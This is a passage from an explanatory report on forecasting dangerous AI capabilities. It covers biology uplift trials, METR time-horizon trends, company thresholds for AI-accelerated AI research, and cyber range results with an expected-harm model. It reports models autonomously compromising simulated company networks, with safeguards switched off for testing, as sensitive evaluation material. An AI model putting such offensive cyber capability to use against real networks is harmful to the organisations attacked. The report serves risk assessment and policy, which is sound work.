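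A small trial can also miss a real effect. Suppose a model raises the share of novices with a feasible plan from 20% to 54%, and one in ten of those with a plan can carry it out. Overall success would rise from 2% to 5.4%. In groups the size of Active Site's, that would be one or two successes without the model and four with it, a difference the trial would probably miss.

AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model, and that those who used it more did better. The second finding is hard to interpret because the most motivated people may both use the model more and work harder at the bench. Active Site avoided this problem in its comparison of the two groups by assigning participants at random.

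### Trials take longer than model releases

Active Site's trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. The results appeared in February 2026, too late to inform Anthropic's decision nine months earlier to introduce stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial.

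Medical research also lags behind model releases. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication. For preprints, which researchers post before peer review, the median was three months.

METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on every new model. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, more than the estimated $0.4 million for the VCT but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Adding another model to a trial is fairly easy once the participants and laboratory are in place, though each extra group needs enough people for a clear result.

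This schedule suits models that a company can still restrict after release. If a trial finds a problem, the company can tighten its safeguards, provided it has already built them. It cannot do this for a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to estimate uplift for models that nobody has yet tested on people. Their method is a regression, which finds the weights that best relate benchmark scores to the uplift measured in trials. With a constant included, it has this form:

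*U* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*B*₁ + *b*₂*B*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*B*ₙ

*U* is the uplift ratio, meaning performance with AI divided by performance without it. Each *B* is a model's score on one benchmark, and the *b* values are the constant and weights estimated from earlier trials. Say three models scored 20%, 30% and 40% on a virology test, and trials found uplift ratios of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. Each additional ten points on the test corresponds to a 0.2 increase in the ratio, so the predicted ratio for a model that scores 50% is 1.8. A company would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passed a limit set in advance.

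The method needs many trials that test different models using the same tasks, similar participants and the same control condition. It also needs scores for all those models on the same benchmarks. Such data hardly exist. Vaccaro's team lists nine earlier evaluations of harmful uplift, four of which published no figure for the effect. For virus reconstruction, Anthropic reported ratios of 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. With only three results, a formula with two benchmarks and a constant will normally fit perfectly even if the benchmarks are irrelevant.

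Active Site's trial adds little to this. Its participants could switch between models from three companies, so the result can't be matched to any one model's benchmark scores. The interval around the result is also too wide to constrain the weights much.

More trials would help with those problems, but the prediction could still fail. Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks are no longer informative. Scores on those tasks may hardly rise even if the models' practical help to novices keeps growing.

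Uplift may also jump instead of rising steadily. If one persistent error stops most novices, a model that makes fewer of the other errors may score higher without helping any more people finish. The next model might avoid that error and help many more people finish, and a line drawn through the earlier trials would not predict the jump. The wrong choices of DNA in Active Site's trial may have been such an error.

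The ratio also has a weakness, because it depends on how many people succeed without AI. If one person in 100 succeeds without a model and five in 100 succeed with it, *U* is 5. If nobody succeeds without it, *U* is infinite. Vaccaro's team would treat an infinite *U* as a warning that the model has enabled a new kind of actor, but in a small trial it may mean only that one lucky novice was in the AI group.

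The method is therefore better suited to choosing which models to put through a trial than to declaring a model safe. A high prediction is a good reason to run a trial, but so few trials support the method so far that a low prediction is only weak evidence of safety.

### Evidence on newer models

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described a laboratory trial with more advanced models as a future study. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the 2025 chat logs and handle badly written questions much better. This makes greater uplift likely, but they did not measure it by having people carry out the new advice.

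After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters expected little change. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. The 2026 figure is barely above the 6.6% who had succeeded with the internet alone. If the improvement in advice leads to better laboratory results, that forecast may be too low, and the forecasters will have overcorrected for their earlier optimism.

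A different design could measure such improvements more cheaply. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave every participant an AI model, randomly assigning either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight.

That was a pilot study on a software task, but biologists could use the same design. They would not have to find people willing to work for weeks without AI, and they could test directly whether a new model is more useful than the last. To estimate whether either model is more useful than the internet, they would still have to combine the result with an earlier trial that had an internet-only group. The best one available for novices in the laboratory is Active Site's, but its estimate has a very wide interval.

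## Automated AI research: extrapolating a trend to a threshold

METR's pilot used a task from AI research, speeding up a program that trains AI. Companies watch for this ability because models that speed up AI research could make every other capability arrive sooner. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that in some economic models, automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months. Governments would then have far less time to prepare for misuse in biology or hacking, and developers might understand their own new models less well.

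Automated AI research has no particular attacker or victim, so a company can't easily set the threshold by working back from a harm. The leading companies define the threshold by how fast AI is improving, but forecasters have mostly extrapolated the length of the tasks that models can complete.

### How the companies word the threshold

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, quote the three main policies:

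- Anthropic's version of April 2026 refers to "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", compared with what the company would expect if AI contributed little to the research. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause.
- OpenAI's version of April 2025 describes a new generation of models arriving in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and this pace lasting several months.
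- Google DeepMind's version of September 2025 has no number. It describes the use of a model to speed up development, with "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates".

Anthropic has since changed its comparison. Since July, the question has been whether progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). This is easier to check because the earlier rate is on record. Under the April wording, the company had to estimate how fast it would be progressing without AI's help.

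### METR's time horizon

A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure because benchmark scores say little about what a model can do in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method:

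1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses an estimate.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

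One way to write the curve is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *H* is the 50% horizon (the length at which *p* is one half) and *b* is the steepness of the curve. For *p* to be 80%, (*t*/*H*)^*b* must equal one quarter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points give a *b* of about 0.8.

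A two-hour horizon refers to how long people take to do a task, not how long the model works on it. When AI agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. The people METR timed were new to each task, as a freelancer would be, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace an experienced employee for two hours. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.

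The table gives 50% horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except for Claude Opus 4.6, whose figure comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
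| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-5's figure is 55% higher than the one published at its release, although the model has not changed. METR has since expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228 and switched testing software. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

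### From four hours to a month of work

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, the time until it reaches a target is:

months = *d* × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

Here *d* is the doubling time in months. Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and the threshold is 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. The threshold is 40 times the current horizon, which is 5.3 doublings. Later models will reach it in 21 months if the doubling time is 4 months, or in 37 months if it is 7.

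Both doubling times have some support. METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days, or a little over six months, for the whole period from 2019, and it described its original trend as doubling about every seven months. Its estimate is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. A doubling time of 89 days would shorten the forecast to 16 months.

The required success rate matters about as much as the doubling time. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour, a ratio of about 14. The table applies those ratios to the model with a 4-hour horizon.

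| Required success rate | Current horizon | Doublings needed | Months if *d* = 4 | Months if *d* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | 5.3 | 21 | 37 |
| 80%, with GPT-5's ratio | 44 minutes | 7.8 | 31 | 54 |
| 80%, with Opus 4.6's ratio | 17 minutes | 9.1 | 36 | 64 |

If a policy refers to AI doing "a month of research work" without specifying a success rate, the date this happens could therefore vary by more than a year depending on the rate chosen. A 50% success rate may be enough when the results are easy to check and the agent can try again, but an agent that works unsupervised on an expensive training run needs to be far more reliable.

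An error in the doubling time matters more than an error in the current horizon, because its effect on the forecast date grows with every doubling that remains. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The estimated doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the forecast date by about five months at the faster pace, however distant the target.

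The choice of tasks can move the date even further. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares METR-based extrapolations with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. He puts the extrapolated 80% horizon of the best models on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would reach 160 hours in 10 months if it started at 26.7 hours, and in 39 months if it started at 12 minutes.

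Part of that gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Some of the remaining gap may come from real tasks that nobody could have completed as written. But a gap of more than thirtyfold is too large to ignore, and METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. A forecast about research inside a company should start from results on the company's own tasks when they exist.

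### Sudden jumps from steady progress

Even steady improvement can produce a sudden jump in a score. Suppose a task has *k* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake makes the result wrong. If mistakes are independent, the chance of completing the task is *p*^*k*.

| Success on each step | Task of 10 steps | Task of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
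| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

On a benchmark of 100-step tasks, a model whose success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95% still scores almost nothing. A forecaster who sees only the final score may conclude that the model has made no progress, just before the score climbs to 37% and then 90%. Giving credit for each completed step would reveal the improvement much earlier. The jump in the final score still matters, because a company can't rely on a model to do 100-step tasks unsupervised until it completes most of them.

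This simple model also explains why horizons can grow exponentially. An AI system with a 99% chance of success at each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. Halving the error rate to 0.5% roughly doubles that to 138. If the error rate per step halved every four months, the horizon would double about every four months.

Real tasks do not fit the model exactly. If task length alone mattered, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but the ratios for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 are much higher. METR found that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Some tasks are hard for AI for reasons other than how long they take a person.

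*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) identifies a related problem in METR's data. For AI, tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard as those that take 30, but above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so a trend line fitted to those years predicts later doublings too early unless underlying ability starts to improve faster. The horizon kept doubling at least as quickly after 30 minutes, which suggests that ability did start to improve faster.

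### Benchmarks that run out and trends that change

A trend is hard to follow once models complete nearly all the tasks. METR's 2026 set had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the two ends of that interval give forecasts 15 months apart. Small decisions in the analysis also matter more for the most capable models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but hardly affected older ones.

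Saturation can also make a forecast impossible to score. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who then joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. By March she thought her forecast was much too low, but METR's tasks could no longer distinguish a 24-hour horizon from a 40-hour one.

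METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

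Forecasters have misjudged the pace in both directions. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 had just scored 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024, so progress had sped up, but less than those arguments suggested. Six months later, Cotra was surprised by how fast progress had been.

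The best-known early example is a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, organised in 2021. Forecasters competed for prizes by predicting benchmark scores for June 2022 and later years. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score at the time was 6.9%. The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual best score was 50.3%. Forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025.

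Google's Minerva model got that score by answering each question many times and choosing the most common answer. With one answer per question it scored 33.6%, still well over twice the forecast, so better elicitation explains only part of the error. As with the Virology Capabilities Test, the forecasters had almost no earlier scores to extend.

The forecasters' errors varied in size and direction. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. On a video-recognition test, their prediction was only about two points too low. On a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering, they predicted 70.4% and the result was 66.6%, so raising that forecast on the assumption that AI always beats forecasts would have made it less accurate.

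A company can make the same mistake when it chooses a trigger. In 2024 Magic, an American start-up that develops coding models, published a policy with a trigger at 50% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. Magic promised that if its models scored higher, it would adopt a full set of tests and safeguards for dangerous capabilities before releasing the models or developing them much further. In January 2025, about six months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 65.9% for R1, a model that anyone could download.

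The promise covered only Magic's own models, so R1 did not trigger it. But a score that had seemed a sensible warning sign soon became ordinary for a good coding model. That would be a serious flaw in a trigger for halting development, but it is less serious in a trigger for starting tests, since testing too early does little harm. Magic's score was also easy to measure and easy for outsiders to check, unlike most of the thresholds that companies use for AI research.

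### Defining the threshold as a break in the trend

Anterola's team propose measuring the pace of progress directly. For cyber and biological misuse they start from expected harm, but for AI research they look for a point at which a company's progress departs from its earlier trend. A model crosses their threshold if it causes AI to progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

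These numbers come from comparing the company policies. A year at Anthropic's doubled rate produces two years of normal progress, and three months at OpenAI's fivefold rate produces 15 months of normal progress, so both yield 12 extra months. OpenAI's version produces that gain in less time and so requires more capable AI. A company that accepts either policy should therefore accept the fivefold version as a minimum.

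The test has three steps:

1. **Measure progress.** The paper uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index stays useful as long as some of its benchmarks are unsaturated, and its owners can add harder ones.
2. **Set the baseline.** An auditor fits a trend to the company's scores over a fixed past period, such as 2024. If the period moved forward each year, a steady acceleration would raise the baseline too, and might never count as a break.
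3. **Look for a break.** The auditor compares the company's newest leading model with one it released at least three months earlier.

The rate of improvement between two models is:

*r* = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

*C* is a model's score and *t* is its release date. The company has crossed the threshold if *r* is at least five times the baseline rate *r*₀.

Anterola and colleagues apply this to Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's own version of the index. Mythos scored 161 in April 2026, about 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, which is a rate of 43.6 points a year. The rate between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 16.4 points a year. Progress was therefore 2.66 times as fast, below the fivefold threshold. It was more than twice as fast, but over four and a half months rather than the full year Anthropic uses, and the calculation does not show how much of the increase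 came from AI.

The main objection is that such a break can be confirmed only afterwards. Suppose progress jumps to five times its usual rate on 1 January. The break can be confirmed on 1 April at the earliest, after 15 months' worth of normal progress. If a government then needs six months to respond, another 30 months' worth will have gone by. The measurement itself also lags, because a model cannot help with the research that produced it, so its effect on research appears only in the scores of its successors. Anterola and colleagues accept that the threshold is backward-looking, and present it as a minimum that companies can improve on.

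A company could also delay confirmation of a break in the trend by releasing a model later, since outsiders usually know only the release date. Auditors with access to unreleased models could prevent that.

A more basic objection is that saying progress is five times faster requires an index on which each point represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such scale exists for AI. If each point above 145 represented half as much improvement as a point below it, the ratio for Mythos would be 1.33 instead of 2.66. Anterola's team address a narrower worry by noting that the trend changes little when different benchmarks go into the index. That makes the number reproducible, but it does not show that the points are equal. The fixed formula is still useful in practice, because a company and its auditor would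 get the same answer.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

In the second half of 2026, outside researchers from METR tried to measure such a break from inside a company. They spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the results, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main figures. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

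The result depends on how one analyses the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that METR's published points also fit a one-off jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The distinction matters for forecasting because faster growth would keep adding to the lead, while a one-off jump would not. METR had stronger evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

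The interval for the estimated speedup includes two, and people who applied Anthropic's threshold to much the same facts disagreed about whether the company had met it. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Anthropic later told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

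METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out in November, almost four months after the date it assessed. People who object to a backward-looking threshold would expect this kind of delay. Anthropic could shorten the delay by using the rule it applied to biology in 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed them. Under that rule, an estimate of 1.97 would have been enough to act on.

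Forecasters also expected progress here to come later than it did. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Writing code and inventing methods

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but this is only indirect evidence that it already does most of the research. A more direct test would be to ask a model to invent a training method as good as one that researchers recently developed and the model has not seen.

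Such a test would work only until the method entered the training data. After that, a newer model might do well because it had been trained on it, so testers would need a new unpublished method for each generation of models. A result on a single research problem would also be weak evidence of how inventive a model is in general.

The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence for a different reason. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 60% + 4% = 64% of its former time, so it goes about 1.6 times faster. Even if coding were instant, the project would go only about 1.7 times faster, because people would still have to choose the questions, wait for experiments and interpret the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) acknowledges this limit. The company announced in September that it had an automated "research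 intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. But it expected overall progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments, and said that people still set the priorities.

OpenAI's later figures show that its agents help much more with some research tasks than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs OpenAI's models. The research group Epoch AI found a similar limit when it tested six models on tasks that its staff do. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

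METR's estimate of a doubled pace is stronger evidence of acceleration than the coding share or any of these task scores, because it concerns the models that the research produced. To work out what the doubling would require, Cotra assumes that computing power for experiments and researchers' labour matter equally, so that tripling the rate of new algorithmic improvements with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she concludes that AI may now make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff informally put the figure at about 12 times. Both numbers are much less certain than the doubling, because hers depends on the assumed formula and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

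Limits like these are compatible with METR's assessment. If people supply the ideas and AI runs many more experiments to test them, research can go twice as fast while the models invent almost nothing. A forecaster who waited for a model to match a human training method could therefore miss the doubling. A model's failure to do so would count against forecasts that AI will soon do research without people, but hardly at all against the claim that Anthropic has reached its threshold.

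## Cyber capability: from test results to expected harm and restricted release

Criminals already break into computer networks for money, so researchers can ask how much AI adds to an existing harm. Their tests are also unusually realistic, because a model can actually take over a practice network, whereas a virology exam only tests whether it can describe the work. In 2026 such results helped companies decide who could use their strongest models, but estimating harm from them is much harder.

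### What the tests cover

In an isolated challenge, a model has to find and exploit a weakness, known to the testers, in one self-contained system. A program can check the answer, so testers can run many challenges and compare models over time. Real attackers rarely face a single machine with a guaranteed way in. The best models score about 93% on Cybench, a common set of these challenges, so Anterola and colleagues leave it out of their proposed cyber threshold.

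A *cyber range* is a simulated network of several connected machines. The model has to get from a starting position to a goal, such as control of the whole network, so it must plan, keep track of what it has learned and recover from mistakes. Ranges usually have no security staff who might notice an intruder and shut it out.

In other tests, models try to find unknown flaws in real software. Security researchers call such a flaw a *zero-day* because the software's maker has had no days to fix it. Success is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the test, but to break in, an attacker also needs a victim who runs the software and whose other defences fail. The same discovery also helps defenders if somebody reports it.

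Results can differ a lot between isolated challenges and tasks on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 isolated challenges at least once. On real software and hardware, it succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the hardest tier, Elite. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 14% of the easy tasks, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Both models did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for AI.

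### How fast the length of cyber tasks is doubling

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses isolated challenges to estimate a cyber time horizon, with a method much like METR's. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* requires an 80% success rate and allows each model 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the faster one by 5.9.

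Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which solved all six of AISI's tasks that take experts more than eight hours, on every attempt. Eight hours is 30 times as long as 16 minutes, or 4.9 doublings, which would take 23 months even at the faster rate.

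Six tasks are too few to show that Mythos Preview's horizon was above eight hours, and AISI had timed experts on only some of them. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the test could not measure how much further the model might go. AISI can calculate a horizon for such models only because of the token limit, since they succeed too often without it. AISI did not know whether the two models represented a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

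### The 32-step network

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network with no active defenders. The model starts inside the network. The table shows results that Anterola's team collected, plus AISI's count for GPT-5.5. All the models had 100 million tokens except GPT-4o, which had 10 million.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full completions |
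|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 (OpenAI) or 3 of 10 (AISI) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 (earlier version) | 6 of 10 (later version) |

The last column shows no progress until April 2026, although the average number of steps had been rising for more than a year. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, then that a later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10. A forecaster who counts only new releases would miss that improvement. The later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a second range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

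Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The 95% confidence interval for 6 in 10 runs from 26% to 88%, and for 3 in 10 from 7% to 65%. These results therefore do not show that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest one, which has stronger security controls and no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that finished.

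*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra finished 11 runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429 in model usage. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. At these median costs, $10,000 would pay for about 23 runs of the older model and 59 of the newer one. AISI had spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

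Real companies have some protection that the range lacked. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. Criminals who use the public version face those safeguards, and their targets may notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would show how much difference they make.

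### The expected-harm model

A range result says nothing about how many people will attack, or what each attack costs the victim. Anterola and colleagues put these quantities into one formula:

Expected harm per year = *N* × *P* × *h*

*N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between a world with the model and the baseline without it:

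Added harm = (*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h*₁) − (*N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀)

Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 cyberattacks a year against small firms, 1% succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The baseline is 100 successful attacks and $200 million in losses a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 1.5%, there are 180 successful attacks and $360 million in losses, so the model adds $160 million in losses a year.

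The extra attempts alone would have added $40 million, and the higher success rate alone $100 million. The remaining $20 million comes from the extra attempts also succeeding more often. A range test helps estimate *P*, but it provides little information about *N* beyond the cost of a run.

The model's last part is a multiplier for how the company releases the AI. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the company's own service. If restricting the AI to vetted customers cut criminals' effective access to a tenth, the multiplier would be 0.1 and the added harm $16 million. Published weights can have a multiplier above 1, because users can remove the safeguards and build the AI into their own tools. At 1.5, the added harm would be $240 million.

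### From $500 billion to $67.9 billion

Anterola's team use, as their real baseline, an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate combines a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and global spending on cybersecurity. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, but many victims never report, and the FBI's figure is not worldwide.

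The estimate includes spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. A government campaign that persuaded companies to buy better protection could therefore raise the measured harm, at least at first.

With public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the paper's central estimate of added harm is $67.9 billion a year. Most of the inputs behind it are the authors' own guesses:

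- how the $500 billion divides among ten types of attack
- how many attempts each type involves, and how often they succeed
- how much AI raises the number of attempts and the success rates
- how much each form of release changes criminals' access

The baseline and range results come from outside sources, but the range results come from tests on an undefended practice network. The paper also gives single figures without carrying the uncertainty in each input through to the total. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on best practice for such models. The EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to use "state of the art" methods but does not define them.

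California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1 billion from a single incident. The added harm of $67.9 billion, or about $13.6 billion with the lowest baseline in the interval, is a worldwide total for a year, so it is not directly comparable. Of the $67.9 billion, $49.65 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing and ordinary malware, each of which does little damage. Because $1 billion is only 0.2% of the baseline, any model that made global cybercrime slightly worse would add more than that.

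The estimate would be hard to check afterwards, because an increase of $67.9 billion is about 14% of the baseline, and nobody knows the baseline to within a factor of two. The estimate also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if AI-based defences prevented half of the added harm from common crimes, the increase would fall to $43.1 billion. Preventing all of that harm would still leave about $18 billion from more skilled attackers.

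The model is more useful for working out what a restriction has to achieve. To bring the $67.9 billion total below $1 billion, a company would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of its level under public release. Nobody has shown that any vetting scheme does this, and the 1.5% target depends on the same guesses as the total. But an auditor can use the calculation to decide what to measure, such as how many criminals pass the identity checks and how often users bypass the safeguards.

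### The proposed threshold

The lowest threshold that Anterola's team propose is any full completion of The Last Ones with 100 million tokens. A model that reaches it would need stronger safeguards. The team fix the token budget so that a company cannot make a model fail by giving it fewer tokens. They do not base their threshold on the dollar estimate.

The paper's safeguard against relying on one lucky run doesn't work. It requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, but with the paper's method, a single success in ten runs already gives a lower end of about 0.3%. Requiring more than 5% would take three successes in ten. Under this stricter rule, GPT-5.5 would have crossed the threshold by AISI's count but not by OpenAI's, so an auditor would also have to decide whose runs to use.

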